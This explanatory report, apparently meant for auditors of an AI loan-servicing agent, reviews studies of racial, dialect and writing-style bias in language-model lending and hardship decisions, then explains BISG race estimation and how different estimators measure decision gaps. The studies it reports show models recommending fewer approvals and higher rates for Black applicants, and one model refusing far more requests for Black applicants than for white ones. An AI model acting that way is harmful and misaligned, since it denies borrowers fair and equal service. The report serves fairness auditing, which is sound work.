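The rewriting did not clearly make individual decisions more stable either, perhaps because a standard version is just another wording of the complaint. Priest also had GPT-4o-mini decide on three standard versions of each complaint and took the majority decision. This lowered the share of pairs with different payment decisions from 4.1% to 3.6%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

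In servicing, the rewriting step could change or remove information the agent needs. At least one of the two checking models flagged a material change in 6.5% of the standardised complaints. If "I go back to full shifts next month" became "the customer expects to return to work", the agent would lose the date that shows the hardship is temporary. A neutral style can also remove signs of distress, so Priest recommends keeping the original complaint for the record and for human review.

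GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini are small and older than the best models available in December 2026. Stronger models may react less to style, but a servicer that handles many messages may choose a small model because it is cheaper. Priest did not vary race, dialect or gender, and told the models in their instructions that only about 3% of complaints end in a payment. A servicing agent would have different instructions, look up policies and exchange messages with the borrower.

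### Mortgage decisions with race stated or implied

Much larger gaps appeared when researchers told a model the applicant's race. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, gave GPT-4 Turbo the details of 1,000 real mortgage applications and changed only the applicant's race and credit score. In the August 2025 version of the paper, the model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. For applicants with below-average credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 points.

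Risk does not seem to justify the racial difference in GPT-4 Turbo's recommendations. Bowen and colleagues examined a separate sample of approved loans, in which Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. When given the borrowers' race, the model still recommended higher interest rates for Black borrowers than for white borrowers of similar credit quality.

They repeated the experiment with eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and all eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Claude 3 Opus also declined many requests. Even with up to ten attempts, it gave a usable answer for only 74% of Black applicants, compared with nearly all white applicants. A servicing agent that did this might leave the borrower waiting for staff while the account moved towards day 60.

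Names and addresses, which a servicing agent does see, had smaller effects. When applicants had distinctively Black names, GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 1.3 percentage points less often and recommended interest rates 0.10 percentage points higher. Placing the applicant in the city with the state's largest share of Black residents, instead of the smallest, raised the recommended rate by 0.06 percentage points but had no significant effect on approvals.

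The name results are therefore the better guide for an auditor. However, the gaps were wider for riskier applicants, and everyone who asks for a hardship plan is already in difficulty. Applicants described as aged 70 were approved 1.6 points less often than those described as aged 30, and paid 0.17 points more in interest. Bowen and colleagues found no significant gap between men and women.

Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated the racial gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Telling the model to comply with fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap. Both tests stated the applicant's race, which a model can easily detect and exclude from its decision. A surname or a dialect may be harder to exclude. Morla and colleagues also cite work by Karvonen and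 Marks in which such instructions stopped reducing hiring gaps once the prompts included realistic detail.

Later tests with names found less discrimination. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. Approval rates did not differ, and two other small models gave similar results. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

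### Requests for financial help

A hardship letter resembles an appeal for charity more than a mortgage application, because the writer explains what went wrong and asks for help. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on 600 charity appeals for rent, medical bills or education. When models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, appeals with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with white names, and Hispanic and Asian names also had a small advantage. When models ranked appeals side by side, appeals with Asian names came 0.07 places lower than those with white names, while Black names made no significant difference.

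In another task, models divided $10,000 among several people who had appealed for money. The stated cause of a person's need affected the split far more than the person's name did. People whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people who had brought it on themselves, for instance by leaving a job. The average racial gap was $121 when the appeals differed enough to hide the purpose of the test. It was $36 when they differed only in the name, because most models then split the money equally.

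An agent might make the same distinction when it judges "temporary hardship", although the car-loan policy says nothing about fault. The borrower whose hours the warehouse cut would then fare better than one who quit and starts a new job next month, even if both can resume payments on the same day. This could produce a gap between groups if one group more often leaves out the cause of the hardship or describes it in a way that makes the borrower seem at fault. A test that varies only borrowers' names would miss this gap, so the auditor should also vary the explanation.

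### Dialect

The main early evidence on dialect comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), by Valentin Hofmann and three co-authors. The researchers gave models the same statement in African American English and in standard American English, then measured which adjectives they associated with the writer. Most models associated African American English with traits more negative than those people had attributed to African Americans in any survey since the 1930s. The same models described African Americans more favourably when the text named their race directly. Neither increasing model size nor training on human feedback reduced the prejudice.

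Later tests mostly confirmed the association. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate about 2,000 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The versions in African American English received lower scores for positive traits such as articulateness and intelligence. The gap generally grew when models saw both versions together. Naming the dialect did not make the models more favourable, as it had in the 2024 study, and often widened the gap.

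*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) compared the adjectives that ten open models associated with four varieties of English when describing tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, did better than standard American English for tenants but worse in the more personal settings. The associations therefore seem to depend on prestige as well as race.

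These results may not apply to deferrals. A model that rates a writer as less articulate might still grant the same plan. Both 2026 studies also used short social-media posts, which are often harder to interpret than a letter about missed payments. Still, an agent that associates a dialect with laziness could give less weight to its speakers' promises to return to full shifts.

### Agents that negotiate, collect or play a role

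Recent tests of negotiation agents mainly measure price and persuasion. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), language models bargained as buyers and sellers while expressing different emotions. Sellers made steep concessions to angry buyers, but these buyers almost never closed a deal. Happy buyers reached agreement more often, although they got worse prices than fearful ones. A collection agent that reacts to emotion this way could treat groups of borrowers differently if their messages tend to differ in tone.

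*Everyone is unique* (2026), which is closer to loan servicing, describes DebtGPT, an agent that negotiates repayment with people in debt. The agent aims to recover money over the long term and give borrowers a better experience. Good average results on these two measures would not show whether different groups of borrowers receive similar terms.

Evidence on the wording of replies is also limited. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* found that models varied their tone with the user's identity, but the users asked for career advice and stated their age, gender or nationality. For a borrower who asks about repossession, what the reply leaves out matters more than its tone.

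In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play invented characters from different groups, 20 from each, and choose between two reasonable actions in an everyday situation. They collected 506 cases in which the choices differed by race, gender identity or political ideology. For example, Native American and Pacific Islander characters used formal channels, such as apps and forms, 40% of the time, compared with 57% for white, Black and Asian characters. Two other models reproduced the order of the groups in more than 92% of the 306 cases the researchers reran.

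The 506 cases do not show how common such differences are, because the researchers searched for large ones. They discarded situations with small gaps and generated new ones up to three times. A servicing agent writes to borrowers rather than role-playing as them, so the atlas is weak evidence of whether an agent would refuse a deferral. It is more relevant to an agent's guesses about what a borrower wants. If an agent assumed that a Native American borrower would prefer a phone call to an online form, that borrower might have no written record of the plan.

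For the atlas, Alexander and colleagues also asked 500 people which cases most deserved attention. Some dismissed a difference because it matched their own stereotype of the group. A servicer should not let staff discard a measured gap just because the behaviour seems realistic.

### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | Task | Models | Cue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priest | Remedy for a complaint | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Jev | Writing style | Up to 0.5 points more payments for older, college-educated or better-off styles |
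| Bowen and colleagues | Mortgage approval | GPT-4 Turbo | Stated race | 8.5 points fewer approvals for Black applicants |
| Bowen and colleagues | Mortgage approval | GPT-4 Turbo | Name | 1.3 points fewer approvals for Black names |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Mortgage approval | Gemma 3 and two other small models | Name | None found |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Hiring, loans, emergency care | Five recent models | Name | None significant after correction |
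| Lukk | Rating appeals for help, 1 to 5 | 14 models | Name | 0.09 higher for Black names |
| Lukk | Ranking the same kind of appeals | 14 models | Name | 0.07 places lower for Asian names; none for Black names |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Rating tweets on 12 traits | Three models | Dialect | Lower on positive traits for African American English |
| Abdullah and Orji | Adjectives about tenants and neighbours | Ten open models | Dialect | More negative for African American English and Nigerian Pidgin |
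| Alexander and colleagues | Choices in everyday situations | GPT-5.4 | Assigned identity | Varies; researchers selected cases with gaps |

Studies disagree partly because they signal race in different ways. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was more than six times as large when race was stated as when it was suggested by names. The type of cue can also reverse the direction of the gap. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small models for one-sentence answers on sensitive topics. The models refused more often when users stated that they were Black, but almost never refused when the request was in African American English.

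Lukk argues that the format of the question, rating or ranking, also matters. Of eight earlier audits, two found that models favoured women or minorities, four found the opposite, and two found both. But Vohra and Ravikiran did not see a reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, loans or emergency care. When they reran Lukk's own appeals, the results pointed in the same directions as Lukk's but were too uncertain to confirm either effect. The format may matter only for some kinds of request. A servicing agent normally handles one borrower at a time, so ratings are the closer comparison unless the servicer also uses the agent to decide which accounts to call first.

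Meta's Llama 3 models approved at least 99% of the applications in Bowen and colleagues' study, so their approval rates could hardly differ by race, but the interest rates they recommended did. Similarly, an agent that offers every borrower some kind of plan could look fair until the auditor compares the plans' terms.

Newer models may also be less biased. The largest gaps come from models available in early 2024, and Vohra and Ravikiran found none in models from 2026. But these experiments also differed in the names and applications they used, and Tripathy and Buckmann found no gap in small models, some of them from 2024.

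Tripathy and Buckmann's result, from 1,500 pairs, may not conflict with the 1.3-point gap that Bowen and colleagues found with names. If decisions differed in 5% of pairs, a test would need about 2,300 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size.

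## Estimating race from surname and address

Matched tests cannot show whether Black borrowers actually get fewer deferrals than white borrowers. To find out, an auditor has to estimate each borrower's race, usually with BISG. This method starts with how people who share the borrower's surname described their race in the census, then adjusts those figures for the racial makeup of the borrower's neighborhood. It might give a borrower an 82% probability of being Black, 16% of being white and 2% of belonging to another group.

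Health researchers introduced BISG in 2009, and regulators later applied it to car loans. The CFPB and the Department of Justice relied on it in part for a $98 million settlement with Ally Financial in 2013, as Greengard and Gelman (2024) note in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*. Critics doubted that these estimates could support such large penalties, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) recount in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*.

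### The formula

Let r be a racial group, s a surname and g a place. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person with surname s who lives in g belongs to group r:

P(r | s, g) = P(s, g | r) × P(r) ÷ P(s, g)

BISG assumes that surname and place are independent within each racial group, so P(s, g | r) equals P(s | r) × P(g | r). Census tables give the racial mix of each surname and each place, which are P(r | s) and P(r | g). Applying Bayes' rule again turns P(s | r) into P(r | s) × P(s) ÷ P(r), and P(g | r) into P(r | g) × P(g) ÷ P(r). The terms P(s), P(g) and P(s, g) are the same for every group, so they drop out, leaving:

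P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(r | g) ÷ P(r)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The auditor calculates the right-hand side for each group, then divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the car-loan borrower has a surname whose holders are 50% Black and 40% white, and lives in a neighbourhood that is 40% Black and 50% white.

| Group | Surname share | Neighbourhood share | National share | Surname × neighbourhood ÷ national | Estimate |
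|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 1.667 | 0.82 |
| White | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.036 | 0.02 |

The address raises the probability that the borrower is Black from 0.50 to 0.82, even though the neighbourhood has more white residents than Black ones. The probability rises because the neighbourhood's Black share is more than three times the national share, while its white share is below the national one. The surname shares already reflect each group's national size, and dividing by the national share avoids counting that size twice. Without that division, the Black and white estimates would both be 0.49.

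The independence assumption is not quite true. In Greengard and Gelman's example, Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. The formula therefore underestimates the probability that someone called Kim in Fort Lee is Asian.

### From the account record to an estimate

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the steps its staff followed but does not require lenders to use them. Staff first removed punctuation and suffixes such as "Jr" from the surnames. For a double surname, they looked up the first word and tried the second only if the first was not on the census list, so Smith-Jones counted as Smith.

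The Census Bureau's surname list includes only surnames that at least 100 people hold. The latest version, in *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), has about 156,600 surnames, which cover roughly 90% of the population. In 2014 the CFPB dropped people with unlisted surnames from its analysis, which removes a larger share of some groups than others. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) checked voter files in Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their race. They found that 16% to 18% of Asian voters had unlisted surnames, compared with 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters and 6% to 11% of white voters.

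A common alternative is to give unlisted surnames the national racial mix. P(r | s) then cancels out P(r), and the estimate is the neighbourhood's racial mix. Dasanaike and Imai instead trained a neural network on the listed surnames to predict the racial mix of unlisted ones with similar spelling or origins. To test it, they estimated the Hispanic share of North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames in each census tract, an area of a few thousand people. The average error was 12.2 percentage points with standard BISG, 9.6 with the surname network, and 3.0 with a version that used the full name. They trained the full-name version on voters in four other Southern states, so it may help less elsewhere.

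Next, geocoding software matches each address to a census area. If the software finds the exact building, the CFPB uses the racial mix of the block group, the smallest area in its method. If it finds only the street or the ZIP code, the CFPB uses the racial mix of the whole ZIP code. The CFPB excludes vaguer addresses. Its *proxy methodology*, the public code for these steps, has used neighbourhood data from the 2020 Census since April 2024.

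A post office box may be nearer to a borrower's work than home, and some ZIP codes contain only post office boxes. A car-loan servicer can often find a home address in the original application or the insurance record. The CFPB's 2014 population files also leave out Puerto Rico. An auditor should compare borrowers there separately, by address, and not drop them, since the GE Capital and American Express settlements both concerned customers in Puerto Rico.

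Borrowers in arrears may have moved without telling the servicer. An old home address is usually better than none, but the auditor should apply one rule to everyone, such as using the address on file on the day of the request. A later address may result from the agent's decision, for example if a borrower lost the car and moved closer to work.

A loan with two borrowers needs two estimates. The simplest rule is to use the estimate for the borrower who asked for help, since the agent answered that person. An auditor might instead want the probability that at least one borrower is Black. If each borrower has a 0.80 probability of being Black, treating their races as independent gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. But most couples are of the same race, so the true figure is probably closer to 0.80.

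### The CFPB's test on mortgage applications

The CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, because mortgage lenders record applicants' race. It started with 216,798 applications and dropped 12% of them, nearly all because the surname was not on the list, leaving 190,435. In the table below, a correlation of 1 would mean the estimates matched reported race perfectly, and 0 would mean they were useless. The last column comes from the CFPB's counts.

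| Reported group | Share of applicants | Share according to BISG | Correlation | Members with an estimate of 80% or more for their own group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82.9% | 79.7% | 0.77 | 88% |
| Black | 6.2% | 7.5% | 0.70 | 39% |
| Hispanic | 5.8% | 6.1% | 0.81 | 65% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 4.5% | 5.0% | 0.83 | 73% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.06 | 1 person of 248 |
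| Multiracial | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.05 | None of 741 |

BISG combines surname and address, each of which is a weaker predictor of race on its own. For Black applicants, the correlation was 0.40 with surname alone and 0.58 with address alone. For Asian applicants, the correlation with surname alone was 0.81, almost as high as with BISG.

The estimates are better at ranking people than at identifying them. In a random pair of one Black and one non-Black applicant, the Black applicant had the higher estimated probability of being Black 95% of the time. But only 39% of Black applicants had an estimated probability of at least 80%, and 12% had an estimate below 10%. Some analysts count a borrower as Black only if the estimate is above a threshold like 80%, which would have missed most of the Black applicants here. The CFPB used the probabilities themselves, so two people who each have a 50% chance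 of being Black count as one Black applicant in total.

BISG overestimated the number of Black applicants by 20%, probably because the census data describe the whole population and mortgage applicants are more often white. Among people who ask for help with a car loan, it could underestimate the number of Black borrowers instead.

### Proxies in bank examinations

The OCC's handbook allows examiners to use such estimates when they review hardship plans. It calls them proxies, meaning any factors that can be used to assign race, sex or another protected attribute when direct evidence is missing. If examiners want to review loss mitigation on mortgages and the file does not record race, the OCC tells them to consult its compliance specialists, statisticians, lawyers and policy staff about using a proxy. The same applies to car loans and other non-mortgage credit at the banks the OCC supervises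 under ECOA, those with assets of $10 billion or less.

Examiners may use proxies to choose pairs of files for comparison or to compare outcomes statistically. The handbook does not prescribe BISG or any other method. Its passage on proxies does not depend on disparate impact, so the OCC's removal of that test in July 2025 should not affect it.

### First names, voter files and language models

Standard BISG gives the same estimate to everyone with the same surname in the same neighbourhood. Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) adds the first name, f:

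P(r | s, f, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(r | f) × P(r | g) ÷ P(r)²

Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) assumes that first name, surname and address are independent within each racial group. If people with the car-loan borrower's first name are 30% Black, 55% white and 15% other, the probability that the borrower is Black rises from 0.82 to 0.93. If they are 3% Black, 85% white and 12% other, it falls from 0.82 to 0.46. BIFSG has been easier to use since April 2026, when the Census Bureau published first names by race, announced in *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026).

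Greengard and Gelman adjust BISG with state voter rolls. The rolls show how many voters with each surname live in each county, so they capture local clusters such as the Korean surnames in Fort Lee. The adjustment, called raking, scales BISG's predicted counts until they match both the number of voters with each surname in each county and a survey's estimate of the state's racial mix. Raking reduced the average error from 10% to 4% in Florida in 2020 and from 7% to 3% in North Carolina. But voter rolls leave out non-citizens and unregistered citizens, and a servicer's borrowers include both.

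An auditor could instead use a language model, since several were more accurate than BISG in Dasanaike's tests on voters. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that the advantage held for voter files that the states never post publicly, which suggests that the models were not simply recalling the records. But the models in these tests assigned each person to a single group, and an auditor needs probabilities. The servicer might also have to send its borrowers' names to another company.

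### Which borrowers the estimates misplace

BISG often misses Black borrowers with common surnames. In the census data that the CFPB used, 22% of people called Smith were Black and 73% were white. With the national shares from the worked case, a Smith in a neighbourhood that is 60% Black and 30% white has a 74% probability of being Black. In a neighbourhood that is 5% Black and 90% white, the probability is about 8%, so a Black borrower called Smith who lives there counts almost entirely as white.

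Some surnames are much more informative than others. The Commercial Dispatch's *Asian surnames have been the fastest growing in the US* lists Washington, Jefferson and Booker among the surnames typical of Black Americans. According to the Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), 91% of people named Garcia are Hispanic. For most Black borrowers, however, the estimate depends heavily on the address, and therefore partly on income. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found large errors for Black Americans in small-business lending, and the errors were related to socioeconomic status.

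The address is least useful where the neighbourhood's racial mix resembles the country's. The neighbourhood and national shares then cancel, and the car-loan borrower's probability of being Black returns to the 0.50 estimated from the surname alone. This is more likely with a whole ZIP code than with a block group, because the larger area combines several neighbourhoods.

Marriage creates a different error, since most married women in the United States take their husband's surname. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) studied more than 38 million voters in six Southern states and counted an estimate as correct if the most probable group matched the voter's stated race.

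| Stated race | Women correctly classified by BIFSG | Men correctly classified by BIFSG |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

Women who share the surname of a partner of another race account for much of the accuracy gap between men and women. North Carolina's voter files record earlier surnames, so Dasanaike could classify the same women under both names. Among Hispanic women who had taken the surname of a man of another race, accuracy was 10.9% with the new surname and 50.6% with the old one. For Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%.

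A servicer may find earlier surnames in the loan application or on credit reports. Some women also keep their original surname as a middle name. If neither is available, the auditor could ignore a woman's surname when she shares it with a co-borrower, but this makes the estimate worse for the many women whose partner is of the same race.

BISG is close to useless for Native American and multiracial borrowers. In the CFPB's test, it assigned 96% of Native American applicants a probability of less than 10% of being Native American. Few surnames belong mainly to either group, and both groups make up a small share of most neighbourhoods. A servicer with many borrowers on or near a reservation might do better using address alone, but it would need to check this against people whose race it knows.

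### Sex, age, national origin and religion

Sex is easier to estimate than race. Most first names belong to one sex at least 95% of the time, according to the Census Bureau, although a few common ones are split almost evenly. The auditor can use the share of women among people with the borrower's first name as the probability that the borrower is a woman. The CFPB has used Social Security records of baby names for this purpose. Those records are annual, so the birth date on file can help with names that were once mostly male and are now mostly female.

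Age is usually on file. Regulation B defines an elderly applicant as someone aged 62 or older, so comparing borrowers above and below that age is a natural place to start.

For national origin, auditors can use the Hispanic probability from BISG or a list of Spanish surnames, which the Federal Reserve has used to examine car lending. BISG's Asian category is less helpful because it combines people of Chinese, Indian, Korean, Vietnamese and many other origins. *ℓBISG* (2026) uses separate lists of names for each group, which could help tell them apart. A preferred language on file is also useful, but it doesn't show where the borrower's family came from.

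Religion is the hardest characteristic to estimate from surname and address. The US census does not ask about it, so no official tables list religion by surname or neighbourhood. Lebanon's voter registry does record religious sect. In Dasanaike's study, a method based on names and localities identified sect correctly for 87% of men and 83% of women, but for only 29% of women registered with the community of a husband from another sect. Auditors in the United States have no comparable registry and would do better to run matched tests with religious cues in the borrower's letter.

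### Keeping race estimates away from the agent

If a servicer stores race estimates in the account record, the agent can read them. LinkedIn faced a similar problem when it wanted to test its AI systems for racial bias. Only about 6% of its US members had stated their race in its survey, and those who answered were not a random sample. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines the survey with BISG.

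LinkedIn's system calculates each member's race probabilities only when a test needs them and never stores them. One part of the company holds the race information and another holds the results of the AI system under test. They exchange encrypted data that neither can read, and only group totals come out. LinkedIn also lets members opt out, and it adds random noise to the survey answers to make it harder to work out any one person's answer from repeated tests.

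More simply, a servicer could give a separate team names, addresses and outcomes under random account numbers. The team would calculate the estimates and report only group results. The agent and the staff who handle accounts would have no access to the team's files.

### Checking the estimates on a lender's own customers

A lender that also makes mortgages can test its method of estimating race on customers who have stated their race. In *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, Zhang (2018) did this with mortgage data at the OCC and found that BISG predicted reported race better than surname alone, address alone, or a simpler combination of the two.

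To test its estimates, the lender hides the race field in its mortgage records, runs the code it plans to use for car loans, and compares the results with the recorded answers. The test should include only customers who stated their own race. When an applicant declines to answer in person, mortgage rules require staff to record race from appearance or surname, and including those records could make a surname method look more accurate than it is.

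The lender then groups customers by their estimated probability. In the CFPB's data, 1,680 applicants had an estimated 50% to 60% probability of being Black. Their probabilities added up to 922, or 55% of the group, but only 736, or 44%, were Black. A lender that saw this pattern would know that its estimates were too high for its mortgage customers.

A simple correction multiplies each probability by the group's share of the lender's customers, divides it by the group's national share, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the lender's customers are 6% Black, 83% white and 11% other, the estimate from the worked case changes from 0.82 Black and 0.16 white to 0.64 Black and 0.35 white. The correction assumes that the lender's customers in each group have the same mix of surnames and neighbourhoods as that group has nationally.

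*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) replaces the neighbourhood shares with a blend of census data and an institution's own records. Suppose a neighbourhood has 400 Black, 500 white and 100 other adults, and the lender gives the census 2% of its normal weight, which reduces these counts to 8, 10 and 2. If the lender knows of 12 Black, 7 white and 1 other customer there, the combined counts are 20, 17 and 3, and the neighbourhood's Black share rises from 40% to 50%. The method does this separately for each outcome, such as approval or refusal, and improved estimates of racial gaps in home-loan and voter data.

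Neither correction is safe to apply to car loans without further evidence. People who are behind on a car loan probably have lower incomes than mortgage customers and may more often be Black, so a correction based on mortgages could shift their estimates in the wrong direction. The lender can reduce this risk by giving more weight to mortgage customers who resemble its car-loan borrowers in age, neighbourhood and arrears. It should also check the results separately for women and men, and for richer and poorer neighbourhoods, because an estimate can be right on average but wrong for each group.

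## How errors in the race estimate distort the measured gap

An auditor with a race estimate for every borrower still has to use those estimates to calculate the gap between groups. Auditors usually do this in one of three ways, which can produce very different gaps from the same records even if the race estimates are correct on average. The best choice depends on how the agent made its decisions, which auditors usually cannot determine from the records alone.

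### Three estimators

The cutoff method assigns a borrower to a group if the borrower's estimated probability of belonging to it is above some level, such as 0.5 or 0.8. The auditor excludes borrowers who are not above the cutoff for any group, then compares the groups as if everyone's race were known.

Weighting counts each borrower partly in each group. Someone with a 0.8 probability of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black borrower and 0.2 of a white one. The estimated offer rate for Black borrowers is:

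sum of (probability of being Black × outcome) ÷ sum of the probabilities of being Black

The outcome is 1 if the agent offered a plan and 0 if it did not. The rate for white borrowers is calculated using each borrower's probability of being white.

Regression fits a straight line to the outcomes, with the probability that a borrower is Black on the horizontal axis. The line's height at 0 is the estimated offer rate for white borrowers and its height at 1 is the estimated rate for Black borrowers, so its slope is the estimated gap.

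An invented portfolio shows how much the results of these methods can differ. A thousand car-loan borrowers ask for a hardship plan. Half have an estimated 0.8 probability of being Black and the other half 0.2, and everyone who is not Black is white. The estimates are accurate, so 400 borrowers in the first half and 100 in the second are Black. In total, 500 borrowers are Black and 500 are white.

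In case A, offers depend on true race. In both halves, the agent offers a plan to 30% of Black borrowers and 50% of white borrowers. This could happen without any record of race, for example if the agent reacts to dialect in the letters. In the 0.8 half, the agent makes 120 offers to Black borrowers and 50 to white borrowers, an overall rate of 34%. In the 0.2 half, it makes 30 offers to Black borrowers and 200 to white borrowers, an overall rate of 46%.

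- With a cutoff of 0.5, the gap is 46 − 34 = 12 points.
- Weighting gives Black borrowers a rate of 0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 46 = 36.4% and white borrowers 43.6%, so the gap is 7.2 points.
- Regression divides the 12-point difference between the halves by the 0.6 difference in probability, which gives 20 points.

In case B, the agent sees only the cue behind the race estimate, such as the surname. It offers plans to 30% of the 0.8 half and 50% of the 0.2 half, and within each half it treats Black and white borrowers alike. Black borrowers get 120 + 50 = 170 offers, or 34%, and white borrowers get 30 + 200 = 230, or 46%, so the true gap is 12 points. The same three calculations give 20, 12 and 33 points.

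| | Case A: offers depend on race | Case B: offers depend on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Offer rate in the 0.8 half | 34% | 30% |
| Offer rate in the 0.2 half | 46% | 50% |
| True gap | 20 points | 12 points |
| Cutoff | 12 | 20 |
| Weighting | 7.2 | 12 |
| Regression | 20 | 33 |

The auditor sees only the offer rates in the two halves. Rates of 34% and 46% could come from case A, where the true gap is 20 points, or from an agent that reacts only to the cue, where it is 7.2 points.

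In both cases weighting gives 36% of the regression figure. This ratio depends only on the race estimates, not on the agent's behavior. The two methods therefore extract the same information from the records and always identify the same group as worse off. Choosing one over the other means making an assumption about the agent.

### When each estimator is right

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out the error in the weighted rate for a large sample:

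weighted rate − true rate = −(average covariance of group membership and outcome) ÷ (group's share of borrowers)

The covariance is calculated among borrowers with the same surname and address, and it is negative if members of the group do worse than the others. In case A it is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.50) = −0.032 in each half, and Black borrowers make up half the portfolio. The error is therefore 0.032 ÷ 0.5, or 6.4 points, which raises the estimated Black rate from 30% to 36.4% and lowers the estimated white rate by the same amount.

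Weighting therefore measures the gap correctly if race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and address, as in case B. If Black borrowers do worse than white borrowers who share their surname and address, weighting understates the gap, because it counts some of the offers made to white borrowers as offers to Black borrowers.

Regression instead requires that, among borrowers of the same race, the outcome be unrelated to the race estimate. In case A, a Black borrower has a 30% chance of an offer in either half, so the condition holds. In case B, that chance is 30% in one half and 50% in the other. Regression attributes this difference to race as well, so it overstates the gap.

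The cutoff method has no equally simple condition because it introduces two errors. It puts some borrowers in the wrong group, which shrinks the gap in case A. It also measures each group using only the members whose race is easiest to estimate, and they may not be typical. In case B, the Black borrowers above the cutoff are the ones whose surnames the agent penalises most.

Chen and colleagues tested the estimators on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 and found that the second error was the larger one. The public data had no surnames, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. The cutoff method overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Black applicants in heavily Black tracts had lower approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere, probably because those tracts were poorer.

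Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 made the overstatement worse and increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63%. Chen and colleagues advise against concluding that a low cutoff is safer, since the overstatement was smaller at 0.5 only because two opposite errors happened to offset each other.

### When weighting and regression bracket the truth

Most agents will probably fall between the two cases. Suppose an agent offers plans to 30% of Black and 40% of white borrowers in the 0.8 half, and to 40% of Black and 50% of white borrowers in the 0.2 half. Race and the cue each change the offer rate by ten points. The true gap is 16 points, which lies between the weighting estimate of 9.6 and the regression estimate of 26.7.

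Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, proved when this happens in general. For a gap to the disadvantage of Black borrowers, two things must be true on average:

- Among borrowers with the same race estimate, Black borrowers do worse than others.
- Among borrowers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability of being Black do worse.

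The first pattern makes the weighting estimate too low, and the second makes the regression estimate too high. If both patterns are reversed, the weighting estimate is too high and the regression estimate is too low, so the true gap still lies between them.

Elzayn and colleagues used this result to study about 148 million US tax returns for 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They estimated that the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 percentage points higher than the rate for everyone else using weighting, and 1.34 points higher using regression. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

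To check the two conditions, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which usually state race. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for those who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. For people who did not claim it, the evidence on the second condition was unclear. The true gap among these people in North Carolina was slightly larger than the regression estimate, so it fell just outside the bracket.

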